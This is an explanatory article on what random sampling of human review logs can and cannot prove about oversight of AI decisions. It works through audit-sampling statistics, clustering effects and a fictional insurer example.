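# What Sampling Audits of Human Review Records Can and Cannot Prove About AI Oversight

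## Review records and the claim an audit tests

Human review of AI output requires a person to approve or change what an AI system produces before it takes effect. Organisations use it where an automated decision can do real harm, such as wrongly refusing a loan or missing a diagnosis. Most keep a log of the reviews, which is the obvious proof to offer when a regulator or customer asks whether people really check the system's work. An auditor testing that proof will usually look at a sample of the entries. How much the auditor can establish from the sample depends on what a log entry is evidence of.

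An entry in a review record begins when the AI system takes in a case and produces an output, which waits in a queue. The reviewer opens it, looks at as much of the underlying case as the screen shows and the workload allows, and then either approves the output or overrides it by rejecting or changing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's part into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. In its medical example, a radiologist notices that an AI tool has misread a scan, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. Nearly all of this happens in the radiologist's head, and an ordinary log records only the last step.

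*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, distinguishes human-in-the-loop review, in which each output passes through a reviewer, from human-on-the-loop monitoring, in which a supervisor watches how the system behaves overall. Only in-the-loop review leaves an entry for every decision, so it is the natural target for an audit of records.

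The word "sampling" can also mislead here. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, uses it to mean that people review only some of a system's outputs because there are too many to review them all. In an audit of review records, by contrast, the organisation says that a person has already reviewed every output, and the auditor checks a sample of those reviews.

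### What a review record holds

A review record is the log entry a review leaves. It normally contains the reviewer's name or user number, the time and the decision, and sometimes a written reason. Published specifications differ on what else it should contain. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats six log fields as mandatory: the AI system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. OWASP, a non-profit that writes software security standards, has a requirement for AI systems that the log of a security-critical action should record who approved it, when, the details of the action and the outcome (quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, 2026).

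*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running networks of AI agents, describes a fuller record of human decisions. It also includes the approver's authority, any modifications, and the information the approver was given. That last field is the most useful addition because an auditor can use it to work out whether a careful person could have spotted the error, though it doesn't show that the approver read the information.

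### How an auditor samples the records

Sampling is routine in financial auditing. The American rules for it are in *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The standard defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a group to evaluate some characteristic of the whole group.

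In outline, an auditor of review logs chooses a population, the full set of records to sample from, and an attribute, a yes-or-no feature to look for in each sampled record. A typical attribute is "The entry has a named reviewer, a time and a decision." A sampled record that lacks the attribute is a deviation. The auditor also sets a tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate at which they would still rely on the control (the accountants' word for a procedure that should prevent or catch errors). The PCAOB gives 5 percent or less as reasonable when the auditor wants a lot of assurance from the sample, and 10 percent or more when other tests will also provide assurance.

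The auditor then draws a sample, and every item in the population should have a chance of selection. The auditor checks each sampled record and counts the deviations. A record the auditor cannot check, perhaps because the file is missing, ordinarily counts as a deviation too. The deviation rate in the sample is the best estimate of the rate in the population. To allow for sampling error, the auditor also calculates an upper limit, the highest deviation rate compatible with the sample at a stated confidence level.

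The sample result describes only the attribute tested. If that attribute is whether a set of fields is complete, the result estimates how often staff or software completed them. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor planning a test of a control must first consider how the sample relates to the test's objective. This is the hard part for human review, because the objective is seldom to find out whether a form is complete.

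### Six claims inside "a human reviewed it"

The EDPS definition of meaningful oversight is closer to what people want from human review: "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions", as opposed to a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. The briefing offers no legal interpretation, so this is a non-binding working definition. It is still demanding, because it requires oversight to improve decisions. In research, Gaube and colleagues similarly judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

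Between a log entry and that standard lie several separate claims, and the phrase "a human reviewed it" runs them together:

1. A record of the review exists.
2. A person made the record.
3. That person examined the case.
4. They could have recognised an error if there was one.
5. They had the authority to act on it.
6. Their reviewing improved the decisions.

Perfunctory review is approval given without examining the case closely enough to notice an error. The claims about the record and the person are true of such a review, but the claim about examination is false. Substantive oversight requires a reviewer who has the ability, information and authority to find and correct errors, and who does so. The claims don't strictly build on one another, since a reviewer can have full authority and no competence. But a reviewer who doesn't examine cases closely enough, can't recognise errors or lacks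 the authority to correct them is unlikely to improve anything.

A log entry shows that a review record exists for that output. But a sample drawn from the review log cannot reveal outputs that nobody reviewed, because every item in the log has a review record. The PCAOB makes the same point about accounts, where an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To test coverage, the auditor has to start from the list of AI outputs, or of decisions that took effect, and look for the matching reviews.

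The entry is decent but incomplete evidence that a person made the record. A user number ties the decision to an account, but whether the account's owner made the decision depends on how the organisation handles shared logins and scripts that approve cases in bulk, which the entry alone cannot rule out. *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013), an alert from the Center for Audit Quality to its member audit firms, reminds auditors of the general remedy: where a control relies on system-generated data, they should also test the controls over the accuracy and completeness of that data.

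A sign-off does not establish that the reviewer examined the case, a problem accountants recognized long before AI oversight became a concern. Auditing Standard No. 2, a 2004 rule that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has since replaced, discusses a signature approving a package of payment vouchers. The signer may have looked at the package only briefly, or not at all. If the signature was not persuasive enough, the auditor had to reperform the control by checking the prices and additions again, and might also ask the signer what they look for and how many errors they have found. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) says that verifying a review was signed off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. A sign-off on an AI recommendation is no more informative than one on a voucher.

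Staff in Australia's Robodebt welfare system, which ran from 2016 to 2019, were formally responsible for validating automated debt notices. According to the EDPS, investigations found that many of them processed the notices without proper review, under internal targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

An overseer can look at an output and still miss an error. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A log field for the information presented bears on availability, but logs don't directly record whether the overseer noticed the information or interpreted it correctly. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, impairs both of these steps.

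Authority is easier to record, but the record may be poor evidence that reviewers could use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and client advisers had the formal power to override it. EDPS describes excessive workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An authority field in those advisers' records could have correctly listed their formal power in every case without showing these limits on its use.

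No single entry can show that review improved the decisions. Showing improvement requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had the AI's outputs gone through unchanged, and that requires knowing which outputs were wrong. As Chaturvedi and colleagues put it, a log records production without establishing correctness. Auditors can calculate the override rate, the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers override, from the log. But whether review helps depends on two rates that the log doesn't provide: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that they override. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and calls for qualitative review of cases alongside the numbers.

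Logs are still useful. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) treats a well-structured record as one input towards a finding of oversight, but not as fulfilling the duty itself, and argues that a record can comply with a logging rule and still fail to support such a finding. Gaps in a log seriously weaken an organisation's claim to review everything, while a complete log is only modest evidence of oversight. EU law also has separate duties to make systems capable of logging and to make human oversight possible.

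### An invented insurer

The following insurer and all its figures are fictional. In an invented case, unlike in a real one, we can compare an auditor's findings with the truth about every decision.

The insurer's AI makes 40,000 claim recommendations a quarter, and 800 of them, or 2 percent, are wrong. Twenty reviewers each receive 2,000 recommendations, including 40 wrong ones, and each reviewer overrides 60 recommendations. Three reviewers are careful and catch 90 percent of the errors they receive. The other seventeen review with little care and together catch 28 of the 680 errors they receive.

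| | Three careful reviewers | Seventeen others | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 6,000 | 34,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Overrides | 180 | 1,020 | 1,200 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Errors caught | 108 | 28 | 136 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 4% | 17% |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 72 | 992 | 1,064 |
| False override rate | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

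The seventeen reviewers do barely better than chance. They caught 28 wrong recommendations with their 1,020 overrides, and would have expected to catch about 20 if they had chosen which recommendations to override at random.

By the EDPS definition, this is not meaningful oversight. Of the AI's 800 wrong recommendations, 664 took effect. Reviewers also overrode 1,064 correct ones. If each of those overrides produced a wrong decision, the insurer ended the quarter with 1,728 wrong decisions, compared with 800 from the AI alone. That count may be too high, since some mistaken overrides might only delay a payment until someone corrects the error. But by the same count, the three careful reviewers reduced the errors in their own cases from 120 to 84, so review at this insurer can work when it is done carefully.

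The auditor knows none of this. The log has 40,000 entries, one for each recommendation, each with a reviewer's signature, a time and a decision. All twenty reviewers have the same override rate. The log does not record which 800 recommendations were wrong.

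## What a clean sample of records proves

Suppose the insurer's auditor draws 60 of the 40,000 log entries at random and finds a reviewer's name, a time and a decision in every one. Auditors have a standard method, attribute sampling, for working out what such a result supports. *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), explains the method step by step, from defining a deviation to evaluating the results. The mathematics has not changed since the guide was published.

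### Defining the deviation and the population

The AICPA defines a deviation as a departure from a procedure that the organisation has prescribed. If the organisation requires staff to stamp every paid invoice "Paid", a paid invoice without the stamp is a deviation. Defining the deviation as "lack of effective cancellation" would be wrong, because the organisation's rules don't require that.

The same restriction applies to a log of AI reviews. An auditor can count entries without a reviewer's name, or approvals from people who are not on the authorised list, as long as the insurer's procedure rules these out. The auditor can count a failure to look properly only if the procedure requires evidence of a proper review, such as a list of the documents the reviewer opened. An organisation that requires little of its reviewers therefore leaves the auditor few possible deviations to count. The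 auditor can also relax the test. If a procedure requires four approvals and the auditor thinks one is enough, AICPA allows the auditor to ignore the other three. A reader can learn very little from a report of "no deviations" without knowing what the auditor counted as a deviation.

The auditor must also define the population carefully. If the insurer redesigned its review procedure halfway through the quarter, the 40,000 entries come from two different controls. AICPA leaves the auditor to decide, based on the purpose of the test, whether one sample can cover both. The auditor must then choose the sampling unit. In AICPA's example, one voucher pays several invoices. If the rules require someone to authorise each invoice, the auditor might sample invoice lines instead of vouchers. Similarly, when a reviewer approves thirty recommendations with one click, the recommendation is a better unit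 than the click because each recommendation affects a different claim.

### From a tolerable rate to a sample size

The AICPA suggests a tolerable deviation rate of 2 to 7 percent when the auditor plans to rely heavily on a control, and 11 to 20 percent when the auditor plans to rely on it only a little. The auditor also chooses how much risk to accept of relying on a control whose true deviation rate is above the tolerable rate. The PCAOB mentions 5 to 10 percent for this risk. A 5 percent risk is the same as 95 percent confidence.

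The sample size then follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of records in the log that deviate. A record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so n records are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the deviation rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The upper limit U is the rate at which that probability has fallen to exactly 5 percent:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

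If the true rate were above U, a clean sample of this size would turn up less than one time in twenty.

With 25 clean records the upper limit is 11.3 percent. With 59 it drops just below 5 percent, which is why AICPA gives 59 as the sample size for a 5 percent tolerable rate when the auditor expects no deviations. With 60 it is 4.9 percent. A tolerable rate of 4 percent requires 74 records, and 2 percent requires 149.

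In the insurer's log of 40,000 records, the auditor's 60 clean entries are compatible with up to about 1,950 incomplete ones, or 4.9 percent. The best estimate from a clean sample is zero, which is correct here because every entry in the log is complete.

The 95 percent means that an auditor who uses this method repeatedly will set the limit too low in at most one audit in twenty. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on tools that flag AI-written text, derives the same formula and warns that it does not give a probability for the true rate. The guarantee also requires the auditor to fix the sample size before looking at any results. An auditor who keeps drawing records until the numbers look good needs a different calculation, and the AICPA has separate tables for auditors who plan to sample in stages.

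For small rates, the formula reduces to U ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this shortcut the rule of three and use it when no cases of a side effect appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For 60 clean records, the rule gives 3/60, or 5 percent, which is close to the exact 4.9. For 25 records it gives 12 percent, which is a little too high.

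### When the sample is not quite clean

One deviation changes the picture more than people tend to expect. The auditor now needs the rate at which a sample of 60 would contain either no deviations or one deviation only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − U)^60 + 60U(1 − U)^59 = 0.05

The answer is 7.7 percent, or more than 3,000 of the insurer's records. With two deviations, the upper limit is 10.2 percent.

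In the PCAOB's example, an auditor tests 60 records with a tolerable deviation rate of 5 percent. An auditor who finds no deviations may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5 percent is acceptably low, and one who finds two or more may conclude that it is too high. The PCAOB doesn't say what to conclude from exactly one. At 95 percent confidence, one deviation in 60 puts the upper limit on the true rate at 7.7 percent, which is above 5 percent, so the sample doesn't support reliance. An auditor who expects occasional deviations should start with a larger sample. For a tolerable rate of 5 percent, a table in the AICPA guide gives 93 records if the expected deviation rate is about 1 percent, 181 if it is 2 percent and 361 if it is 3 percent. The guide includes sizes as large as 361 only as illustrations and doesn't suggest that testing so many records would be worth the cost.

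Real file reviews often use fewer files. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits American health plans, proposed checking a random sample of up to 40 files on refused treatment for evidence that the plan sent its decision on time (*UM Accreditation 2025 Proposed Standards Updates*). A plan that passes on 90 percent of files gets the top score. A plan with four late notices in 40 would therefore get the top score, although the upper limit on the failure rate for that result is above 20 percent in AICPA's table. NCQA also has a procedure from 1996 called "8 and 30" after the numbers of files it uses (NCQA, 2018). Eight clean files give an upper limit of 31 percent, and thirty give 9.5 percent. These samples may be adequate for scoring a plan or spotting widespread failure, but they are weak evidence that failures are rare.

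### Finding a rare fault

An auditor can also use the equation to work out how many records to check for a good chance of finding at least one fault, assuming a given share of records is faulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes audits for organisations that automate AI research, includes a table of these numbers. At a failure rate of 5 percent, 14 audits give an even chance of finding at least one failure, 45 give a 90 percent chance and 90 give a 99 percent chance. At a failure rate of 25 percent, 17 audits are enough for a 99 percent chance.

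Detecting rarer faults takes a much larger sample. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case of a fault that affects 0.1 percent of records, the auditor needs to sample 2,995 records, the smallest n for which 0.999^n is no more than 0.05. In the insurer's log, 0.1 percent would be 40 records, which is a lot if even one wrongly refused claim is serious. If a software bug had let 40 claims through without a reviewer's name, the auditor's sample of 60 would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of them. A sample sized for an ordinary 5 percent tolerable rate is too small to reliably find faults this rare.

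### Why a fixed percentage has no constant meaning

The formula for the upper limit does not include the size of the log. The chance of drawing a deviating record depends on the share of records that deviate, and that share can be the same in a log of 5,000 records as in a log of five million. Removing the records already drawn changes the share slightly, but the effect is noticeable only when the sample is a large part of the log.

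As the number of records in a population grows, the sample an auditor needs soon stops growing much. According to AICPA, an auditor who expects a deviation rate of 1 percent and can tolerate 5 percent needs 45 records from a population of 50, 64 from 100, 87 from 500, and 93 from either 5,000 or 100,000. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian standard that conforms with International Standard on Auditing 530, describes the effect of population size as negligible.

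A rule such as "we audit 5 percent of reviews" therefore gives very different assurance in different places:

| Records in the log | 5% share | Upper limit if all are clean | 10% share | Upper limit if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 25.9% | 20 | 13.9% |
| 1,200 | 60 | 4.9% | 120 | 2.5% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 4,000 | 0.07% |

These limits are slightly too high for the smallest log, because the auditor has sampled a sizable share of it. Even so, a small office that audits 10 percent of its reviews knows much less about its own deviation rate than a large one that audits 5 percent.

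Network Health, an American health insurer, has such a rule for files on practitioners' credentials. Its *delegation and oversight policy* allows it to audit 5 percent of an outside organisation's files or 50 files, whichever is less, with a minimum of eight files of each of two types. An organisation with 400 practitioners would have 20 files checked, for an upper limit of about 14 percent if they were all clean. One with 1,000 or more would have 50 checked, for a limit of about 6 percent. The cap of 50 makes sense because further growth in the population hardly changes what a sample of 50 can show. The 5 percent rule makes the assurance weaker for smaller organisations.

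*Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, by Matthew Arthurs in Insurance Thought Leadership, objects to fixed percentages for another reason. Arthurs is writing about the share of AI outputs that people review in the first place, and argues that no percentage means much apart from the decision at stake and the harm a mistake could do. In his example, an insurer goes from 1,000 AI-assisted decisions a week to 5,000 and cuts human review from 10 percent to perhaps 5. The number of reviewed decisions rises from 100 to 250, so the insurer can estimate a rate more precisely, but the number of unreviewed decisions rises from 900 to 4,750. The share reviewed matters a great deal if the purpose is to stop bad decisions, but the precision of an estimate of how often log entries are incomplete depends almost entirely on the number of records checked.

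### Drawing the records

All of this arithmetic assumes random selection, which is simplest to do by numbering the records and letting a computer pick. Auditors also use systematic selection, taking records at a fixed interval after a random start. AICPA warns that this can go wrong if the population has a pattern. If a building firm's payroll lists each crew leader followed by nine workers, choosing every tenth name gives either all crew leaders or none. The insurer would have the same problem if its software assigned cases to the twenty reviewers in a fixed rotation. A sample of 50 from 40,000 means taking every 800th record, so all 50 would belong to one reviewer.

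Taking a block of neighbouring records is worse. The AICPA gives the example of an auditor who checks every voucher from three days of the year. Regardless of the number of vouchers, the auditor has sampled only three of about 250 working days, which is generally too few to support a conclusion. Similarly, an auditor of AI reviews who asks for last Tuesday's log learns only about that day's reviews.

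Picking a few reviewers and checking several records from each lets the auditor sit down with those reviewers and see their screens, but it creates a similar difficulty because one person's records tend to resemble each other. A reviewer who leaves the reason field blank on one claim probably leaves it blank on others, so the twentieth record adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two records from the same reviewer are no more alike than any two records, and 1 when all of a reviewer's records are the same.

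The design effect gives the cost. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* defines it as the factor by which a clustered study must enlarge its sample to match one that selects individuals independently. For m records from each reviewer it is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If an auditor checks 20 records from each of three reviewers and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 60 records then provide roughly as much information as 60 / 6.7, or about nine, independent ones. If all 60 are clean, the upper limit is around 28 percent, instead of the 4.9 percent it would be for 60 independent records.

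More records from the same three people barely help. Even if the auditor read all 6,000 of their entries, the effective sample size would stay just under ten, because it can never exceed the number of reviewers divided by ρ. (The formula assumes a very large pool of reviewers, so it somewhat understates the effective sample size for a team of twenty.) If each reviewer's records were all identical to one another, the effective sample size would equal the number of reviewers, here three, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains for patients in medical practices.

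*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.20, with a very wide range. At 0.1, the 60 records would give as much information as about 21 independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 or more seems plausible where the deviation is a personal habit, but auditors would have to measure it in their own logs.

A study of health records in Rwanda shows how this affects a real audit plan. Community health workers there keep registers on the households they visit, and supervisors wanted to identify areas where too many registers were wrong. In *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013) calculated how many households the supervisors would have to revisit. They wanted at most a 10 percent chance of passing an area with errors in 25 percent of its records, and at most a 10 percent chance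 of failing one with errors in 5 percent. If households were drawn independently, 20 were enough. If errors were correlated within each worker's records, with ρ at 0.1, the supervisors needed 45 households from three workers or 136 from two. The two-worker plan is impossible because it requires 68 households from each worker, and a worker is responsible for only 40 to 60.

Similarity among each reviewer's records weakens the result when an auditor chooses a few reviewers first and samples only their records. It doesn't affect a simple random sample from the whole log, so the 4.9 percent limit still holds for the insurer's 60 records, which were drawn from all 40,000 entries.

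### Sampling each reviewer separately

A random sample can miss some reviewers entirely. A sample of sixty records from twenty reviewers averages three per reviewer, but about 64 percent of such samples will contain no records from at least one reviewer. Auditors can prevent this by stratifying, which means dividing the population into groups and drawing from each. Drawing three records from each reviewer would guarantee that all twenty appear.

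AUASB points out that an auditor can project results from one group only to that group, and three clean records from a single reviewer give an upper limit of 63 percent for that reviewer. To bring the limit below 5 percent for every reviewer, the auditor would need 59 records from each, or 1,180 in all, which is probably too many for most audits. A reasonable compromise is to take a small random sample from everyone and a larger one where there is reason for concern, such as from a new reviewer or one who handles the most expensive claims. If the auditor samples some groups more heavily than others, the overall estimate has to weight each group by its real size.

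*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* likewise lets auditors choose cases for their importance, or because automated metrics suggest that human review was lacking, but recommends that a portion of audits be random or stratified so that the organisation can follow trends. Cases an auditor picks on suspicion are often the most productive to read, but they can't support a statement about the whole log because the auditor chose them for being unusual.

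### Outputs that never reach the log

A sample from the log will miss entries that someone has removed, as well as outputs that nobody reviewed. AICPA gives the example of a filing cabinet with some of the year's vouchers missing. A sample from that cabinet supports a conclusion only about the vouchers that remain. An export from a review log can be incomplete in the same way. AUASB requires auditors who sample to obtain evidence that the population is complete.

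Some of that evidence is easy to collect. The *Financial Audit Manual* from GAO (2025), the US Congress's audit office, lists typical controls over records, including numbering forms in advance and investigating any gap in the sequence, and comparing independent sources, such as units billed and units shipped. For an AI system, the equivalent is to number every output when the system produces it, then match three lists: the outputs the AI produced, the reviews in the log, and the decisions that took effect in the payments system. The insurer's auditor would find 40,000 entries on the first list and 40,000 on the second. A claim that appears among the payments but not in the review log was paid without a recorded review.

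Review records sometimes leave out outputs by design, because many organisations send only uncertain ones to a person. How many outputs count as uncertain can depend heavily on how the AI is instructed. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable versions of the instructions. Accuracy varied little between versions, from 68.2 to 70.3 percent. But a hypothetical rule that flags any output with a confidence score below 0.99 for human review would have flagged anywhere from 0.9 to 41.0 percent of outputs, depending on the version. In the version with 0.9 percent, the model reasoned before answering, and the unflagged outputs were only 68.7 percent accurate. Part of the difference may come from how the experiment extracted the score, which in that version could reflect a point before the model's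 final answer. The experiment didn't involve human reviewers. Even so, an organisation with such a rule could have a flawless review log that covers less than 1 percent of its AI's outputs, so its auditor needs to test the rule as well as the log.

### Faults that records can establish

Within these limits, sampling from records is a good test for several important failures. If the auditor draws 60 outputs from the AI's own list and finds a matching review for each, then with 95 percent confidence no more than 4.9 percent of outputs lack a review record, which is solid evidence of coverage. Missing sign-offs are just as easy to count.

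Finding approvals by the wrong people takes one more step. GAO says that in a typical approval control, people with the authority to approve a transaction do so under established policies. An auditor can compare each name in the sample with the list of people who held that authority on that day, and will find any approvals by staff who had left, by trainees or by a software service account. The auditor can also compare the time of the review with the time the decision took effect. If a review is dated two days after the insurer refused the claim, and both clocks are right, the review came too late to prevent the refusal, and the statement that a person approved the output before it took effect is false for that claim.

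A deviation is often useful for more than calculating a rate. AUASB tells auditors to investigate the nature and cause of each one, and notes that several deviations may share a feature, such as a location or a period. The auditor may then examine every record with that feature. For example, if a late review in the sample came from a weekend batch job, the auditor would next check all the weekend batches. A deviation does not show that the decision itself was wrong, though. The PCAOB observes that a payment without evidence of approval may still have been proper.

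The auditor doesn't need a sample for many of these tests. A computer can check 40,000 entries for a missing name or an impossible date about as easily as it can check 60, and when every entry has been checked, the auditor doesn't need to calculate an upper limit. Sampling is useful when a person has to open each case, for instance to confirm a reviewer's authority from paper files.

### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

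Auditing standards distinguish two ways a test can mislead. One is sampling risk, the chance that the sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than the same test would give on every record. The auditor may trust a control that is worse than the sample suggests, which makes the audit ineffective, or distrust one that is better than the sample suggests, which usually just means more work. The upper limit guards against misplaced trust, and a larger sample reduces the risk further.

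Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to sampling. AUASB's examples are using an inappropriate procedure, misinterpreting the evidence and failing to recognise a deviation. The PCAOB adds that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a material error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that before taking comfort from a drug trial's report of no side effects, anyone reading it should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) does not account for non-sampling risk, because it assumes that the auditor tested each record for the right thing and judged it correctly.

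According to the PCAOB, good planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible. That is fair for most accounting tests, where a suitable procedure exists and the main danger is carelessness. It is harder to accept for human review of AI, because a complete, signed entry is the easiest thing to check but may be poor evidence that the reviewer examined the case. At the insurer, sampling risk caused no error. The auditor concluded that few entries, if any, were incomplete, and none were. But 664 wrong recommendations took effect in the same quarter, each with a complete log entry.

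## Why a larger sample cannot repair a weak indicator

The insurer's auditor could respond to these doubts by checking more records. If 600 sampled entries were all complete, the upper limit on the share of incomplete entries would fall to about 0.5 percent, and checking all 40,000 would remove sampling error. The auditor would still not know whether the reviewers had read the claims, because a careless review at this insurer leaves the same entry as a careful one. An auditor can work out how strongly a sign-off indicates careful review by treating it like a medical test, with careful review as the condition to detect.

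Here a careless review means an approval or override made with little examination of the case. Every other review counts as careful.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. For a sign-off, it is:

P(sign-off if the review was careful) / P(sign-off if the review was careless)

We update a belief by multiplying its odds by this ratio. Someone who thinks a review is equally likely to be careful or careless starts with odds of 1 to 1. Evidence with a ratio of 4 moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

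A sign-off is good evidence of a careful review only if careless reviews often lack one. This condition is easy to overlook because nearly every careful review has a sign-off.

Suppose the software fills in the reviewer's name and the time, and won't close a case until the reviewer enters a decision. Every review then has a complete entry, whether or not the reviewer was careful, so both probabilities are 100 percent and their ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them, even 40,000 times. Someone who gave the reviewers a 30 percent chance of being careful before the audit should still give them 30 percent afterwards.

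An optional field is slightly more informative. Suppose staff complete it in 99 percent of careful reviews and 98 percent of careless ones, and compare a team whose reviews are all careful with a team whose reviews are all careless. If records are independent, the chance that all 60 records in a sample have the field completed is 0.99^60, or 55 percent, for the careful team and 0.98^60, or 30 percent, for the careless team. The ratio is about 1.8, so such a sample moves even odds that a team is careful to only about 1.8 to 1.

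In theory, more records would help a little. The auditor would need 296 records in a row without a blank to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of careful review, and even the careful team has only about a 5 percent chance of producing such a run. Each blank halves the odds, because blanks are twice as common after careless reviews. Allowing for blanks, the auditor would typically need around 960 records from a careful team to reach 20 to 1.

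A computer could check 960 records in a moment, but the audit relies on the weak assumption that the auditor knows exactly how often each team completes the field (99 and 98 percent). A redesigned form could easily change the completion rate by a percentage point, which is the whole difference between the two teams. A very large sample would measure the rate precisely, but the auditor still couldn't tell a careless team from a careful one with a clumsier form.

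### A more informative attribute

Now suppose the insurer's claims system also records whether the reviewer opened the case file before deciding. Assume that reviewers open the file in 95 percent of careful reviews and 40 percent of careless ones. The first rate is below 100 percent because a few claims are clear from the on-screen summary. Like the insurer, these rates are invented.

| Attribute | Share of careful reviews | Share of careless reviews | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent | Even odds after five records with the attribute |
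|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory sign-off | 100% | 100% | 1 | does not occur | 1 to 1 |
| Optional sign-off | 99% | 98% | 1.01 | 0.5 | 1.05 to 1 |
| Opened the case file | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 0.08 | 76 to 1 |

One opened file is stronger evidence of a careful review than 60 clean optional sign-offs combined. An unopened file is even stronger evidence of a careless review, because files go unopened twelve times as often in careless reviews as in careful ones.

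Even so, when most reviewers are careless, an opened file is fairly weak evidence that an individual review was careful. The insurer's three careful reviewers would open 5,700 files and the other seventeen would open 13,600. Only 30 percent of these 19,300 reviews would be careful, compared with 15 percent of all reviews. Of the 20,700 reviews without an opened file, only 300 (1.4 percent) would be careful. Checking for unopened files is therefore a very good way to find reviews that probably weren't careful.

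### Estimating how many reviews were careful

The odds in the table compare two extreme teams, and the insurer's team is a mixture. What the auditor really wants is the share of reviews that were careful. Let c be that share, s the rate at which careful reviews show the attribute, and f the rate at which careless reviews show it. The overall rate in the log, q, combines the two groups:

q = cs + (1 − c)f

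Solving for c gives:

c = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of a screening test that is sometimes wrong.

At the insurer, 19,300 opened files out of 40,000 reviews is 48.25 percent. Someone who read that figure as the share of careful reviews would think nearly half of them were careful. The correction gives:

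c = (0.4825 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.15

This is the true figure, since three of the twenty reviewers are careful and all twenty have equal workloads. The auditor worked it out from a field in the log and two known rates, and could not have done so from any number of sign-offs alone.

An estimate from only 60 records is much less precise. The standard error of the observed rate is √(0.4825 × 0.5175 / 60), or 6.5 percentage points, and the correction increases it to 11.7 points by dividing by s − f, which is 0.55. A 95 percent interval extends about 23 points either side of the estimate, so a typical sample would put the share of careful reviews between zero and 38 percent. About one sample in twelve would contain so few opened files that the formula would give a negative answer.

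The sign-off is a weak indicator because s − f, the divisor in the formula, is zero or close to it. When the field is mandatory, s and f are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero and has no answer. If it is optional, the difference is 0.01, and dividing by that multiplies the sampling error by 100. To estimate the share of careful reviews to within 5 percentage points from the optional field, the auditor would need about 280,000 records, seven times as many as the insurer's log contains.

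### Where the two rates come from

The auditor has to estimate s and f from a validation study, which is a set of reviews for which other evidence establishes whether the reviewer examined the case. The auditor can then count how often reviewers opened the file when they examined the case and when they did not. One way to get this evidence is to record reviewers' screens and, right after some decisions, ask them about details that appear only in the file.

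The validation study has sampling error of its own. When the errors are independent and fairly small, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

[Var(q) + c² Var(s) + (1 − c)² Var(f)] / (s − f)²

When c is 0.15, the weight is 0.02 on the careful group's rate and 0.72 on the careless group's rate. Most of the insurer's reviews are careless, so the auditor mainly needs to know how often careless reviewers open files. The next table gives the margins of error at 95 percent confidence, in percentage points.

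| Records checked | With exact values of s and f | With s and f from 100 careful and 100 careless reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 16 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 15 |

With a validation study of this size, checking the entire log instead of 1,000 records barely improves the estimate. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 890 validated reviews of each kind, even if a computer had checked every entry in the log. The auditor's time is better spent on the validation study than on the log.

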